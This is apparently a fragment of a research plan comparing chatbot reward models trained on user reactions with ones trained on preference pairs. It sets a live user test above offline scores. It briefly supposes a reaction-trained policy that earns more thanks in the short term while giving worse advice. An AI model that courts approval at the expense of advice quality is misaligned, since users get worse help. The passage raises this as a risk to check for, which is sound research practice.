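| Both pointwise models win across prompts, whatever the source | Single-response labels, which annotators could also provide |

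The two reward models could easily rank differently on the same-prompt and cross-prompt tests. If the model trained on user reactions did better only on the cross-prompt test, that would support using reactions to monitor a chatbot and preference pairs to train one.

The live test should override the others if they conflict. If the policy trained on reactions gets more thanks in the first week but loses users or gives worse advice over two months, its reward model's high accuracy in predicting reactions would be a reason not to train with it.
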